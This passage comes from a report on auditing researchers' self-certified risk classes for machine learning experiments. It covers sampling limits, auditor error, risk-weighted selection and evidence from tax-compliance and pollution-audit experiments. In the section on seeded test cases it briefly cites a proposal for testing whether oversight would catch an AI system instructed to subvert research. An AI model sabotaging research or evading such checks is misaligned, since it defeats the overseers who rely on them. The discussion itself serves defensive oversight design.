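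Adding such limits together makes them more pessimistic. Suppose the laboratory has ten teams that file 400 certifications each, and 20 audits of each team come back clean. The limit for each team is 80 wrong certifications, which adds up to 800 for the laboratory. The pooled sample of 200 audits gives a limit of only about 86. The sum is so much higher because each team's limit assumes the auditors were unusually lucky to miss that team's wrong certifications, and they are very unlikely to have been that lucky with all ten teams. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining rule-of-three estimates compounds their pessimism in general.

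There is also a case against using the upper limit to make decisions. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, cautious limits can backfire when used in later calculations, and it is better to combine the new data with what is already known. Suppose that 400 audits in the two previous quarters found six misclassifications. If the rules and the staff have not changed much, the laboratory can add this quarter's 200 audits, for a total of six findings in 600. That is 1%, or 1.4% after correction for sensitivity, which suggests about 57 wrong certifications a quarter. A manager deciding how many reviewers to hire should probably use 57. The upper limit of 86 is better for judging how bad things could be given this quarter's sample alone.

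### Tolerable error in financial auditing

Financial auditors use the same mathematics to decide whether a company's controls work. They first set a *tolerable rate*, the highest rate of departures from a control that they will accept without changing their view of it. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US public-company audit regulator (PCAOB), suggests 5% or less where the auditor wants to rely heavily on a control, and 10% or more where other tests support the conclusion. In its example, an auditor who finds no departures in 60 items may conclude that the true rate is probably below 5%, which matches the rule of three (3/60 = 5%).

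This kind of sampling is called *discovery sampling*. The auditor picks an unacceptable error rate and samples enough items to have a good chance of finding at least one error if the true rate is that high. It suits cases where the auditor expects to find no errors.

Auditors who expect a few errors need larger samples. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) gives sample sizes for a tolerable departure rate of 5% and a confidence level of 90%. Auditors can accept a control if they find no departures in 45 items, or at most one in 78, two in 105, three in 132 or four in 158. The larger samples make a reasonably good control less likely to fail by chance. If 2% of certifications are wrong and auditors recognise 70% of these, the laboratory fails the 45-item test about 47% of the time but the 158-item test only about 7% of the time.

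GAO forbids an auditor who finds one departure in 45 items from examining 33 more and using the 78-item row. At a true departure rate of 5%, a single 45-item test wrongly accepts the control about 10% of the time. Allowing the extension raises that to 14%, because a control that fails the first test can still pass on the larger sample.

These sample sizes are small by the standards of the invented laboratory, but a 5% tolerable rate would mean accepting up to 200 misclassified experiments a quarter, or 286 if the auditors recognise only 70% of errors. Financial auditors can accept a 5% rate partly because they have other evidence. GAO says it uses a 90% confidence level because the sample is combined with interviews, observations and direct tests of accounts. A missing approval also does not necessarily make a payment wrong, and PCAOB notes that misstatements ordinarily occur at a lower rate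 than departures from a control.

The same is true of experiments to some extent, since most misclassified experiments probably do no harm. But a laboratory that audits self-certifications may have no other check on them. If it sets a limit of 20 wrong certifications a quarter, it needs about 800 clean audits to show with 95% confidence that it has stayed within that limit.

Financial auditors also have a rule for missing evidence that a laboratory could adopt. GAO requires an auditor to count an item as a departure if its records are gone and no other procedure can test it. Auditors replace an item to which the test does not apply, such as a properly cancelled cheque. For certifications, auditors would count an experiment with deleted logs as misclassified and replace one that the researcher cancelled before it ran. If three of the quarter's 200 audits find errors and six others have no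 logs, the rule raises the number of failures from three to nine.

### When the auditors are wrong

The PCAOB uses the term *nonsampling risk* for the risk of errors that would remain even if auditors examined every item. For example, an auditor might examine a misstatement and fail to recognise it. The PCAOB says good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems optimistic for machine learning experiments, where the only sign of a misclassification may be one outbound connection in a long log.

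Auditors can also flag a certification that was correct. Suppose they do this for 5% of correct certifications. At a true misclassification rate of 2%, they flag an average of 2.8 wrong certifications, as before, and 9.8 of the 196 correct ones. Only 2.8 of the 12.6 flagged cases, about 22%, are real. The general formula for this share is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)f),

where f is the false-alarm rate. Real cases are in the minority because there are so many more correct certifications to be wrong about. If every flag brought the 20-day loss from the earlier examples, about ten honest researchers a quarter would suffer it, compared with about three whose certifications were wrong.

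A second reader who examines each flagged case without knowing the first auditor's reasons can remove most of the false alarms with little extra work. If she has the same error rates and her mistakes are independent, she confirms about 2 of the 2.8 real cases and only 0.5 of the 9.8 false ones, so 80% of confirmed cases are real. But the two readers together recognise only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of misclassifications, so 200 audits with no confirmed finding are consistent with as many as about 122 wrong certifications, instead of 86. The laboratory can limit this loss by giving the second reader more time and evidence than the first, or by sending disagreements to a third. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because two readers who misunderstand a rule in the same way will make the same mistakes.

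Second readers are much less useful for finding missed errors. About 187 of the 200 certifications pass the first reading, and on average only 1.2 of these are wrong. A second reader would have to reread nearly all of them to learn anything about sensitivity.

A better way to measure sensitivity is to mix *seeded test cases* into the auditors' work. These are certifications that the laboratory knows to be wrong, with realistic configurations and logs, which auditors examine without knowing they are tests. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan et al., in which an organisation tests whether its oversight would catch an AI system instructed to subvert research. If the auditors recognise 28 of 40 seeded cases, their estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 83%. The limit of 86 after a clean quarter could then be anywhere from 72 to 113. Forty extra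 audits would take 20 working days, or a fifth of the normal workload, so a laboratory might spread them over a year.

The seeded cases also have to be as hard to detect as real ones. A configuration that openly names the wrong model will inflate the estimate of sensitivity, because a researcher trying to deceive an auditor would take more care. At least one of the people writing the cases should therefore know how to hide things in logs.

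With estimates of both error rates, the laboratory can correct the overall result. The share of audits that end in a flag is r = qd + (1 − q)f, and solving for q gives

q = (r − f) / (d − f).

In the example, 12.6 flags in 200 audits make r equal to 6.3%. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by 65% gives the true misclassification rate of 2%. But the result depends heavily on f. If the laboratory believed f was 4%, it would estimate a misclassification rate of 3.5%, and if it believed f was 6%, it would estimate 0.5%. It is safer to remove the false alarms through second reading and appeals before estimating the rate, and then divide by the sensitivity of the whole procedure.

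### Choosing more audits where risk is higher

So far every certification has had the same chance of selection. Suppose instead that a program gives each certification a risk score, and that the 400 with the highest scores include 40 of the 80 misclassifications. The laboratory audits 150 certifications from this group and 50 from the other 3,600.

In the high-scored group, the auditors select 150 of 400 experiments, or 37.5%. On average, that sample includes 15 of the group's 40 misclassifications, and the auditors recognise 10.5 of them. Elsewhere they select 50 of 3,600 experiments, or 1.4%, and find about 0.4 misclassifications. The plan therefore finds about 11 misclassifications a quarter, compared with about 3 from 200 random audits. If the score were worthless, the high-scored group would hold only its proportional share of 8 of the 80 misclassifications, and the plan would still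 find 2.8 on average, as many as random selection. Tax authorities' records give some idea of how well such scores perform in practice.

A worthless score weakens deterrence. The detection rate for a false certification in the high-scored group is about 26%, twice the 13% needed to deter someone who would save three days, but outside the group it is only about 1% (one in 103).

A clean result under the risk-weighted plan also proves less about the laboratory as a whole. After 200 random audits without a finding, the upper limit was 86 wrong certifications. If all 200 audits in the risk-weighted plan are clean, the upper limit outside the high-scored group alone is about 300, because only 50 of the audits are done there.

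The two groups are what statisticians call *strata*, parts of a list that auditors sample separately. PCAOB recommends similar grouping to reduce the number of items needed, and allows auditors to examine all items for which they will not accept any sampling risk. A laboratory could, for example, audit every certification that concerns data on pathogens. PCAOB says that all the items subject to sampling should have an opportunity to be selected, and a random floor guarantees this. With a floor of 2%, the laboratory would do 72 audits outside the high-scored group and 128 inside it, and find an average of 9.5 misclassifications instead of 10.9.

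The uneven sample also overstates the laboratory-wide rate. After correction for sensitivity, it gives nearly 8% instead of 2%. *Inverse-probability weighting* fixes this by counting each finding as one divided by its certification's chance of being selected. In a simple example from PCAOB, an auditor who examines every twentieth item and finds $3,000 of overstatement projects $60,000 for the whole population. In the laboratory, a finding in the high-scored group counts as 400/150, or 2.7 certifications, and a finding elsewhere counts as 3,600/50, or 72. On average, the weighted findings total 56, with 28 from each group, and dividing by the 70% sensitivity gives the correct 80.

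The method is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average over many quarters, but a single quarter's estimate can be far off. In about two quarters out of three, the 50 audits outside the high-scored group find no misclassifications, and the estimate is near 40. A misclassification found in those audits adds 103 to the total. The weights also require a known selection rate above zero for every certification. Cases that an auditor picks because they look odd have no known selection rate, so they have to stay out of the estimate.

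The next table compares ways of dividing the 200 audits. Its last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far a quarter's estimate typically falls from the true value of 80.

| Audits in the high-scored group | Audits elsewhere | Selection rate elsewhere | Misclassifications found | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 5% | 2.8 | 47 |
| 50 | 150 | 4.2% | 4.7 | 41 |
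| 100 | 100 | 2.8% | 7.8 | 47 |
| 150 | 50 | 1.4% | 10.9 | 64 |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 14 | no estimate |

An even split finds nearly three times as many misclassifications as a proportional sample and estimates the total just as precisely. If the score is as good as this example assumes, a laboratory has little reason to audit purely at random. A more lopsided split finds more misclassifications, but it makes the estimate less precise and lowers most researchers' chance of being audited. The best split depends on whether the laboratory cares more about catching misclassifications or about knowing how many there are, but 150 and 50 looks too lopsided for a laboratory that also wants deterrence.

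### Runs that fail together

Misclassifications often share a cause. If 40 researchers had certified "no internet access" because they relied on the same misconfigured environment, like the one in Anthropic's July incidents, all 40 certifications would have been wrong.

This affects what the laboratory should sample. Suppose that its 4,000 certifications come from 100 environments with 40 certifications each, and that two environments are faulty, which makes all 80 of their certifications wrong. A random sample of 200 certifications has a 94% chance of identifying at least one of the 80 as wrong. Two random audits from each environment raise that chance to 99%, because they are certain to include four of the wrong certifications. Auditing everything in five random environments also takes 200 audits, but has only a 10% chance of including either faulty environment, although it is convenient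 because an auditor who has learned how an environment works can check the rest of its runs quickly.

The rule of three can greatly understate the possible failure rate under the convenient plan. Two hundred clean audits seem to limit the failure rate to 1.5%, but the auditors have examined only five environments, and finding no faults in five of 100 environments would still allow over 40% of the 100 to be faulty. In Bodkin and colleagues' table of required audits, 45 random audits give a 90% chance of finding a failure at a 5% failure rate. The table explicitly assumes that failures are independent, so auditing 45 contributions that all depend on one faulty component would give much less assurance.

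The auditors' mistakes can also share a cause. The 94% and 99% figures assume that auditors have an independent 70% chance of catching each wrong certification. If the fault leaves no trace in the logs, they will pass every certification from that environment, however many they examine.

Clustering helps auditors who follow up on what they find. In the example, a random sample of 200 has about a 76% chance of catching at least one wrong certification from a given faulty environment. If auditors respond to each finding by checking everything else that used the same environment, they will uncover an average of about 61 of the 80 misclassifications, compared with 2.8 without the follow-up. A lookback should therefore cover the environment as well as the person. The extra findings must be excluded from the estimated misclassification rate because auditors found them by following a lead, not by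 random sampling.

GAO auditors may treat an organisation's locations as one population if the controls belong to a single system. They consider how uniform the controls are, whether local staff can change them, how much central oversight there is, and whether each location needs its own conclusion. By these standards, teams that use the same locked network settings could share a sample, while a team that runs its own machines would need a separate one. Separate samples require many more audits. At 60 audits per team, separate conclusions about ten teams would take 600 audits a quarter.

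One certification can also cover many runs, especially when a researcher's agents launch them. Suppose the 4,000 certifications cover 20,000 runs, and 40 of them are wrong but cover 100 runs each. Only 1% of certifications are wrong, but 20% of runs took place in the wrong tier. The first figure is the right one for judging how carefully researchers fill in the form, while the second better reflects the laboratory's exposure to harm. Auditors who care about the second could select certifications with probability proportional to the number of runs they cover, which PCAOB lists as a form of random selection. They could still estimate the first by weighting each sampled certification by the inverse of its selection probability.

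## Field and laboratory experiments on the threat of audit

Sampling theory covers what auditors can learn from a sample, but not how researchers behave once they know that audits happen. Ordinary enforcement records are a poor guide to this behavior because auditors go where they expect trouble. *Tax Systems* (Slemrod, 2002) gives the example of a tax authority that audits one region more often, perhaps because it suspects the people there. A high audit rate would then go together with a lot of evasion even if audits deter it. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who faces the heavier threat of audit. Nobody appears to have run one on researchers who certify their own experiments, so the evidence comes from taxpayers, village officials and polluting factories.

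### A warning that the audit is certain

In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file and contact them about any discrepancies. The letter threatened lookback as well as audit, warning that the department might also review returns from earlier years if it found irregularities. A control group of 3,449 similar taxpayers received no letter. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared how much each group's reported income and tax changed from one year to the next.

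The department oversampled people with very low or very high incomes, as well as people it considered high-risk, meaning those with business or farm income who paid estimated tax during the year. The table shows the difference in state tax between those who received the letter and those who did not, with 95% intervals calculated from Coleman's standard errors.

| Group | Difference in tax | Standard error | 95% interval |
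|---|---|---|---|
| Low and middle income | +$87 | $36 | $16 to $158 |
| The same, reweighted to match the population | +$41 | $24 | −$6 to $88 |
| High income (over $100,000) | −$288 | $2,482 | −$5,150 to $4,580 |
| Most responsive subgroup | +$736 | $213 | $320 to $1,150 |

Low- and middle-income taxpayers, who make up 97% of the population, reported about 6% more income and paid about 6% more tax than the control group. After reweighting, the dollar figure is half as large and not statistically significant. Coleman got a more precise result from the balance taxpayers still owed when they filed, which depends less on ordinary swings in income. The reweighted effect on that balance is $51, with a standard error of $18. So the threat very likely worked, but its effect on the average person was modest.

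The threat of audit worked much better on people who had more opportunity to cheat. Within the low- and middle-income group, high-risk taxpayers paid $186 more, almost 10% of their tax, while low-risk taxpayers paid $36 more. The subgroup in the table's last row is about 1% of taxpayers. A computer program found it by searching many possible subgroups for the largest effects, and Coleman warns that a repeat of the experiment would probably find somewhat smaller ones.

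If most people are honest, the response to the threat of audit should be concentrated in a few. Coleman cites an estimate by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), based on audits, that the 12% of taxpayers who each owe more than $500 in additional tax account for 86.5% of unpaid tax. The earlier example, in which 20 of the 200 researchers lie when they gain by it, assumed a similar concentration. A laboratory that looked only at the average researcher could easily conclude that audits have little effect, even if they had greatly changed the behavior of the few who would otherwise lie.

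The warning also increased late filing among high-risk, middle-income taxpayers, from 4.9% in the control group to 8.2% among those who received the letter. Recipients may have been checking their figures, as the warning was meant to encourage, but a laboratory that adopted self-certification to save time should expect to lose some of that time to audits.

Another limitation of the Minnesota experiment is that the department knew what people reported but not what they owed. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod interpret the increase as a sign of earlier noncompliance, which is the natural reading, but some frightened taxpayers may have dropped deductions they were entitled to. Similarly, a researcher might send a harmless experiment to review as a precaution. In the invented laboratory, 3,920 of the 4,000 certifications are correct.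 If the threat of audit moved just 2% of those into the review queue, reviewers would get about 78 needless cases a quarter, nearly as many as the 80 wrong certifications that the audits are supposed to reduce. Counting the certifications filed would not distinguish this from an improvement in honesty.

### When the form is an opening bid

The high-income taxpayers in Minnesota complicate the result. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) reports that their declared income fell sharply relative to the control group. Coleman is more cautious about the same experiment. A few people at this level have enormous swings in income from year to year, so the average difference was tiny compared with its standard error. A test based on ranks, which extreme cases cannot dominate, did find a negative effect but could not measure its size in dollars. But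 21% of the high-income taxpayers who received the letter reported additions to their taxable income, compared with 13% of the control group.

Blumenthal and colleagues explain the fall by treating an audit as a negotiation. On this account, someone with complicated finances and a good adviser does not expect the auditor to find a single true figure. If they expect a close examination anyway, they have reason to treat the return as a first offer and start low. The data do not establish this explanation, and it would be unwise to rely on it heavily because the high-income comparison included only 582 people, counting controls.

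It nevertheless closely resembles the situation of a researcher whose experiment sits near the edge of a risk class. An auditor cannot look up a figure to settle the earlier question of whether a cached copy of a website counts as internet access. A researcher who knows that an audit will happen, and that the worst likely outcome is an argument about definitions, may as well claim the lighter class and see whether the auditor objects. More audits would not discourage her much, and might even encourage her, because they give her a chance to argue her case. A laboratory can reduce this problem by letting researchers ask for a ruling before they file and by publishing the rulings. It could also treat a researcher more severely for certifying a doubtful case without asking than for relying on a ruling that turned out to be wrong.

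### What moral appeals, help and better forms did

Minnesota tested cheaper alternatives alongside the audit letter. It offered 3,448 taxpayers a special telephone line for help with state and federal tax. Only 14% of them called, slightly below the normal rate, and the offer had no net effect on income reported or tax paid. The department had also improved its ordinary telephone service that year, so the special line was only slightly better than the good help already available to other taxpayers. The result is therefore weak evidence against giving researchers someone to ask for help.

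Two other groups, each of about 20,000 people, received letters that contained no threat. One letter explained what taxes pay for, and the other said that most people file honestly, contrary to what many Minnesotans believed. Coleman found a modest positive effect from the second letter, but Slemrod later wrote that neither had a significant impact. A laboratory might still tell its staff that 98% of certifications are correct, since doing so takes little effort, but the evidence doesn't justify expecting much effect.

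The department also tried a longer tax form, with separate lines for items that the standard form combined. More people then claimed a subtraction, often for a child's school expenses, because the form reminded them of it and not because their honesty had changed. This is a small argument for asking about each fact separately in certifications, as in the five questions set out earlier, instead of asking for one overall judgement of risk.

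Taxpayers whose previous year's return the department had corrected in routine processing reported more income when they received the audit letter. The letters were randomly assigned, but the corrections were not. It seems plausible that people take a threat more seriously from an authority that has already noticed an error of theirs. If so, it may be worth correcting even a trivially mislabelled form and telling the researcher.

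### Facts the taxpayer does not control

A Danish experiment measured what people should have reported, which the Minnesota experiment had not done. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. In the second year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The first-year audits show how much people evade, a comparison of the two halves shows the effect of being audited, and the letters show the effect of a threat alone.

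In Denmark, employers, banks and others report much of a person's income directly to the tax authority. Evasion was close to zero on this income but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. The audits and the letters both raised self-reported income in the second year, but neither affected income that third parties had already reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income in Denmark, so the low total may reflect a lack of opportunity to evade rather than unusual honesty.

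This is probably the most useful result in the literature for a laboratory. Where software can fill in the answer from a source the researcher does not control, an audit has hardly any false reporting left to deter. Auditors could then spend their half-days on the other answers, which require judgement and are easy to misreport, such as whether a dataset concerns dangerous capabilities.

But the source has to be independent. An employer who reports wages has its own records and no particular reason to help an employee evade tax. A job configuration is different, because the researcher usually writes it. If she types a misleading model name into it and the software copies that name onto the form, the laboratory has automated the false statement. Firewall logs are closer to the Danish employer's wage reports, provided a different team runs the firewall. The model's identity should come from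 the stored weights that the job loaded, not from the researcher's label for them.

The outside reports also come from parties that do not benefit from a false tax return, such as a bank reporting interest paid. If a whole team is late for a deadline, a teammate who confirms that the network was off may benefit from a false confirmation, so it is not independent in the way the bank's report is.

### Whether the stated probability matters

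The deterrence condition predicts that a researcher who stands to gain 3 days and lose 20 will lie at a detection rate of 12% but not at 14%. People will behave this way only if they pay attention to the detection rate.

Some of the Danish letters told people that they would certainly be audited, and others that half of the people in their group would be. The effect was larger when the letter stated the higher probability, as the standard model predicts. But both probabilities are far higher than a laboratory with two auditors could achieve.

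Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, found something different in Uruguay. They worked with the national tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that together paid more than $200 million a year in tax. The letters gave truthful, randomly assigned information about matters such as the probability of an audit and the size of penalties. If firms weigh costs and benefits as Allingham and Sandmo's 1972 model assumes, those told of higher audit probabilities or larger penalties should pay more tax. The team later surveyed firms about their beliefs about audits and used administrative records to measure their tax payments.

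Telling firms about audits raised compliance, but not in the pattern the model predicts. Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that the message frightened firms and that frightened people neglect probabilities. They say audits may deter evasion as scarecrows deter birds, through fear rather than a calculation of risk.

The two results can probably both be right. People can respond to being told that an audit is certain rather than merely possible, without responding much to whether its probability is 5% or 10%. The Danish letters also threatened individuals with audits in a single coming year, while the Uruguayan letters mostly informed firms about a process. These results don't rule out a response to probability at the low rates that matter here, but a laboratory that raised its selection rate from 5% to 19% and expected false certifications to fall sharply once the rate passed the threshold would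 be relying more on theory than on evidence.

If audits deter false certification mainly through fear, the simplest improvement is to make them more visible. A line on the certification form saying that auditors will examine some entries costs nothing, and researchers see it as they decide what to certify. But a firm in Uruguay read only one letter, whereas researchers gradually learn the real selection rate. A warning without actual audits should not be expected to deter them for long, so the reminder seems useful alongside a credible selection rate but a poor substitute for one.

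### Tax games, and audits that miss things

Economists also study these choices in laboratory games. Participants earn or receive money, decide how much to declare, pay tax on that amount, and face a random audit with a known probability and fine. *From the Lab to the Field* (Mascagni, 2016) describes how research has gradually moved from such games to real taxpayers. The games are artificial, but they let an experimenter change a single factor that no tax authority would willingly change, such as the skill of its auditors.

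In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that an audit uncovers, which is closely related to audit sensitivity. Participants began declaring more income after effective audits and less after ineffective ones. Those who had been relatively compliant reacted most strongly.

In the simple deterrence formula, only the product of selection and sensitivity matters. A laboratory could select 20% of certifications and recognise 35% of the errors, or select 10% and recognise 70%, and get a detection rate of 7% either way. Kasper and Alm's result suggests that the second plan is better. If 80 certifications are wrong, auditors following the first plan would examine 16 of them on average and pass about ten, while under the second they would examine 8 and pass between two and three. Someone whose wrong certification passes an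 audit may conclude that her method works or that the auditors are not thorough. The second plan also needs only half as many audits, so the same staff can spend twice as long on each one.

The stakes in these games are small, and participants lose nothing outside the experiment. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the games are not a reliable guide to its size in a workplace.

### Raising the rate to 100%

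Olken's 2007 paper *Monitoring Corruption* describes an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government ordinarily audited about 4% of such projects, but in randomly selected villages it announced in advance that an audit was certain. To measure theft, Olken had independent engineers estimate what each finished road should have cost and compared their estimates with what the village claimed to have spent.

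Making audits certain reduced the missing share of spending by about eight percentage points, a large improvement, but around a fifth of the money was still missing. In the basic model, a certain and accurate audit with a sufficient penalty should bring theft close to zero, so the auditors must have missed a good deal, or the officials doubted that a finding would have serious consequences. More relatives of the project leaders also got jobs on the audited projects, which suggests that nepotism, which was harder to object to, replaced some of the theft. A researcher under heavy audit might likewise stop misstating which model she uses and start stretching the definition of a dangerous dataset.

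The engineers' measurements matter as much as the audits. Had Olken counted the irregularities that government auditors found, the villages that were certain to be audited would have looked far worse than the others because auditors had looked there. The invented laboratory would have the same problem as soon as it expanded its programme. If it goes from 200 random audits to 800 and behaviour does not change, the number of findings rises from about 3 to about 11. If the threat works and halves the number of wrong certifications, findings still double. To a manager who judges the programme by its number of findings, the audits will appear to cause the problem they are reducing. A better measure is the rate of findings per audit, corrected for the audits' sensitivity.

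### Who audits the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and traditionally each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for a random group of factories. The experimenters assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also received extra pay for accuracy.

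Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new rules, they reported far more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The limits and fines had not changed, but the plants responded because a false clean report had become hard to get.

The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell whether the random assignment, the payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. But each has a counterpart in audits of machine learning experiments. For example, the team under audit should not pick its auditor, and an auditor's bonus or next promotion should not depend on that team's manager. This is hard to arrange in a laboratory of 200 researchers, since the few people who understand the experiments well enough to audit them will often have worked with the people who ran them.

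Repeat checks need some adaptation. In Gujarat, false reports were so common that a modest number of second measurements exposed them. In the hypothetical laboratory, missed errors are too rare for this to work, so seeded test cases are needed instead. Second readings are still a worthwhile check on effort, because a reader who opens the same logs can tell whether the first auditor opened them.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a later experiment by the same group, in which the Gujarat regulator inspected a random set of plants more than twice as often as the others. Those plants were only slightly more likely to comply. The regulator reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters and was already fairly good at choosing which plants to visit to find them, so the additional inspections mostly turned up violations it was not going to punish.

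Together, the two experiments support improving the quality and consequences of audits before increasing their number. They are also evidence against choosing every audit at random, since inspectors may know things about a plant or team that random selection ignores. That does not justify dropping the minimum level of random audits.

### From taxpayers to colleagues

These studies all concern money, whereas a false certification saves time. A tax evader can compare the tax saved with the fine in the same currency and has until the filing date to think about it. A researcher compares an experiment that could start tonight with a loss that is partly reputational and may not come until next quarter. Because she cannot look up the consequences of being caught, she may well behave more like the frightened firms in Uruguay than like the calculating taxpayer in the model. Under a deadline, she may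 also ignore the threat altogether, and none of these experiments tested people under time pressure.

Taxpayers also rarely know their auditor, whereas colleagues do, and this could either strengthen or weaken the audit. Being caught in a false statement by someone at the next desk is more embarrassing than getting a letter from a tax office, which strengthens deterrence without any formal penalty. But the auditor has to keep working with the person she reports, so she may be reluctant to report at all. Gujarat's old system shows how badly auditing can fail when the auditor depends on the audited, although the pressure there was commercial.

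The kind of audit differs too. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) observe that most evaluations have looked either at random programmes of face-to-face audits or at correspondence audits, conducted by letter, that target a single issue. Few studies have examined the deterrent effect of correspondence audits on the people who go through them. Checking a certification against logs, perhaps without ever speaking to the researcher, is closer to a correspondence audit. If the auditor finds nothing, the researcher may not notice that an audit took place, in which case it can hardly change anyone's behaviour. So auditors should probably tell researchers about clean results as well.

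A laboratory could try to settle some of this by running its own experiment, but it would need many audits. Minnesota's statistician calculated that about 1,600 taxpayers would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in tax paid. A sample of that size was enough because every taxpayer supplies a dollar figure, and the previous year's figure helps to predict it. A certification provides less information because it is only right or wrong, and it is nearly always right. Suppose that half of the 200 researchers face a higher audit rate, which lowers their misclassification rate from 2% to 1%. If audits detect 70% of misclassifications, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,300 audits in each half. The total of 6,600 is more than all the certifications filed in a quarter and would take 3,300 days of work. If the threat instead cut the rate from 10% to 5%, about 1,300 audits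 in total would be enough. Both totals treat certifications as independent, but one careless researcher can file many wrong ones, so the real requirement is higher.

People in the two halves would also talk to each other. In February 1995 a St. Paul newspaper reported on the Minnesota letters, and other papers followed. Coleman thinks the coverage, if anything, made the threat more credible. Members of the control group could have read it too, and if some became more careful, the experiment understated the effect. Inside one company, such news would spread within an afternoon. Several laboratories could reduce both problems by pooling their results and assigning audit rates by site, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a misclassification.

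## Records of tax audits and audit inspections: choosing cases by risk

A laboratory that cannot run such an experiment can still learn from the IRS and the PCAOB, which have audited for decades and choose some cases by risk and others at random. Their records give a rough idea of how well risk-weighted selection works, and they are less encouraging than the earlier example, in which a tenth of the certifications contained half the errors.

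### Random audits as training data

In its manual on ordering returns for examination, the IRS (2023) tells staff to start audits based on signs of noncompliance or other criteria, such as selection for the National Research Program (NRP). The NRP picks returns at random. Its main purpose is to collect data on compliance, and recovering tax is secondary, according to the IRS's *National Research Program Overview* (2023).

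The random audits supply the data for the risk score. *The IRS's Intensified Audit Attack* describes the NRP's predecessor, in which examiners went through randomly selected returns line by line. The IRS used the results to build a scoring system known as DIF, which compares each line of a return with the averages for similar taxpayers. The IRS is more likely to audit returns with higher scores. The same cycle would work for certifications. Auditors examine a random sample thoroughly, and an analyst looks for features that are more common in the wrong certifications than in the correct ones. A program then scores every new certification on those features, and the auditors concentrate on those with high scores while still drawing a new random sample.

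Random audits are unpopular because they burden people whom nobody suspects. Laffie, in *National Research Program*, reports that the NRP's predecessor ended amid cost overruns and complaints about its intrusiveness. The IRS hoped to handle more NRP cases without meeting the taxpayer, but in the first phase examiners chose nearly 90% of 46,007 cases for face-to-face audits and accepted only 5.5% as accurate without one. A later round covered 13,000 people, according to NPR's *Random Tax Audits Return to the IRS*. A laboratory's audits can be much less intrusive, because an auditor can compare a certification with the logs without taking any of the researcher's time.

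People also have to believe that the draw is random. In July 2022 a media outlet reported that specific taxpayers might not have been selected at random for the 2017 and 2019 NRP audits. The head of the IRS and members of Congress then asked for a review, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, published *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) in response. A laboratory can prepare for such doubts by keeping the list it drew from, the program it used and the random seed, the number that determines which cases the program picks. Anyone who suspects an auditor of targeting a colleague can then repeat the draw.

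### Why a score decays without the random part

Suppose the laboratory's risk score depends mainly on tool use, and auditors examine only the certifications with high scores. Some researchers then begin training small models on copied web pages, a few of which contain attack code. Their certifications get low scores because nothing like them appears in the old findings. Nobody audits them, so they produce no new findings, and retraining the score on the latest audits does not help. The score will look accurate because every misclassification that auditors find has a high score.

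A random floor breaks this circle, but slowly. If the new practice produces 20 wrong certifications a quarter, the floor is 2%, and auditors catch 70% of the wrong certifications they check, they have about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one within a year, compared with no chance without the floor.

TIGTA's review of DIF said that the models behind the scores needed more frequent updates and that the IRS had last revised the controls and procedures for developing them in May 2014. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) proposes another source of training data, the results of ordinary examinations. These are plentiful and recent, but most of them come from returns that somebody already considered risky. They can improve a score's ranking of familiar problems, but only random audits will reveal problems that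 the score misses altogether.

Ordinary audits also make it hard to tell whether a score works. TIGTA found that in most classes of individual returns, those with the highest DIF scores did not bring higher net assessments than those with lower scores. The IRS rejected TIGTA's recommendation to find out why and replied that NRP data support its models. Both could be right, because examiners may have had some other reason, such as a tip, to pick the low-scored returns they audited, so those returns were probably worse than the low-scored returns they left alone. A fair test has to compare high-scored and low-scored returns within a random sample.

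A laboratory has far fewer cases than the IRS to learn from. At a true misclassification rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 70%, 13,000 random audits would yield about 180 findings, perhaps enough to train a simple score. The invented laboratory's 200 audits a quarter would yield about three findings. Even if all of those audits were random, it would need about 16 years to reach 13,000, and by then its rules, models and staff would have changed. It should therefore start with a few written rules, such as a higher selection rate for any run with a command line, and use the random audits to check whether those rules still select the experiments most likely to be misclassified. Several laboratories that used the same form could pool their findings and learn faster.

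### How often the IRS audits, and what people misreport

The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025. *Compliance presence*, part of the IRS's annual statistics, shows that audit rates rise steeply with income. The rates below are for 2021 returns, the latest for which the time limit on audits has passed.

| Total positive income | Share of 2021 returns that the IRS audited |
|---|---|
| $1 million to $5 million | 0.9% |
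| $5 million to $10 million | 3.9% |
| $10 million or more | 6.6% |

By the end of fiscal 2025, the IRS had audited 0.36% of all individual returns from 2015 to 2023, according to Sam Brotman's *IRS Audit Statistics 2026*, a tax firm's summary of IRS numbers. The invented laboratory's 5% selection rate is about 14 times as high.

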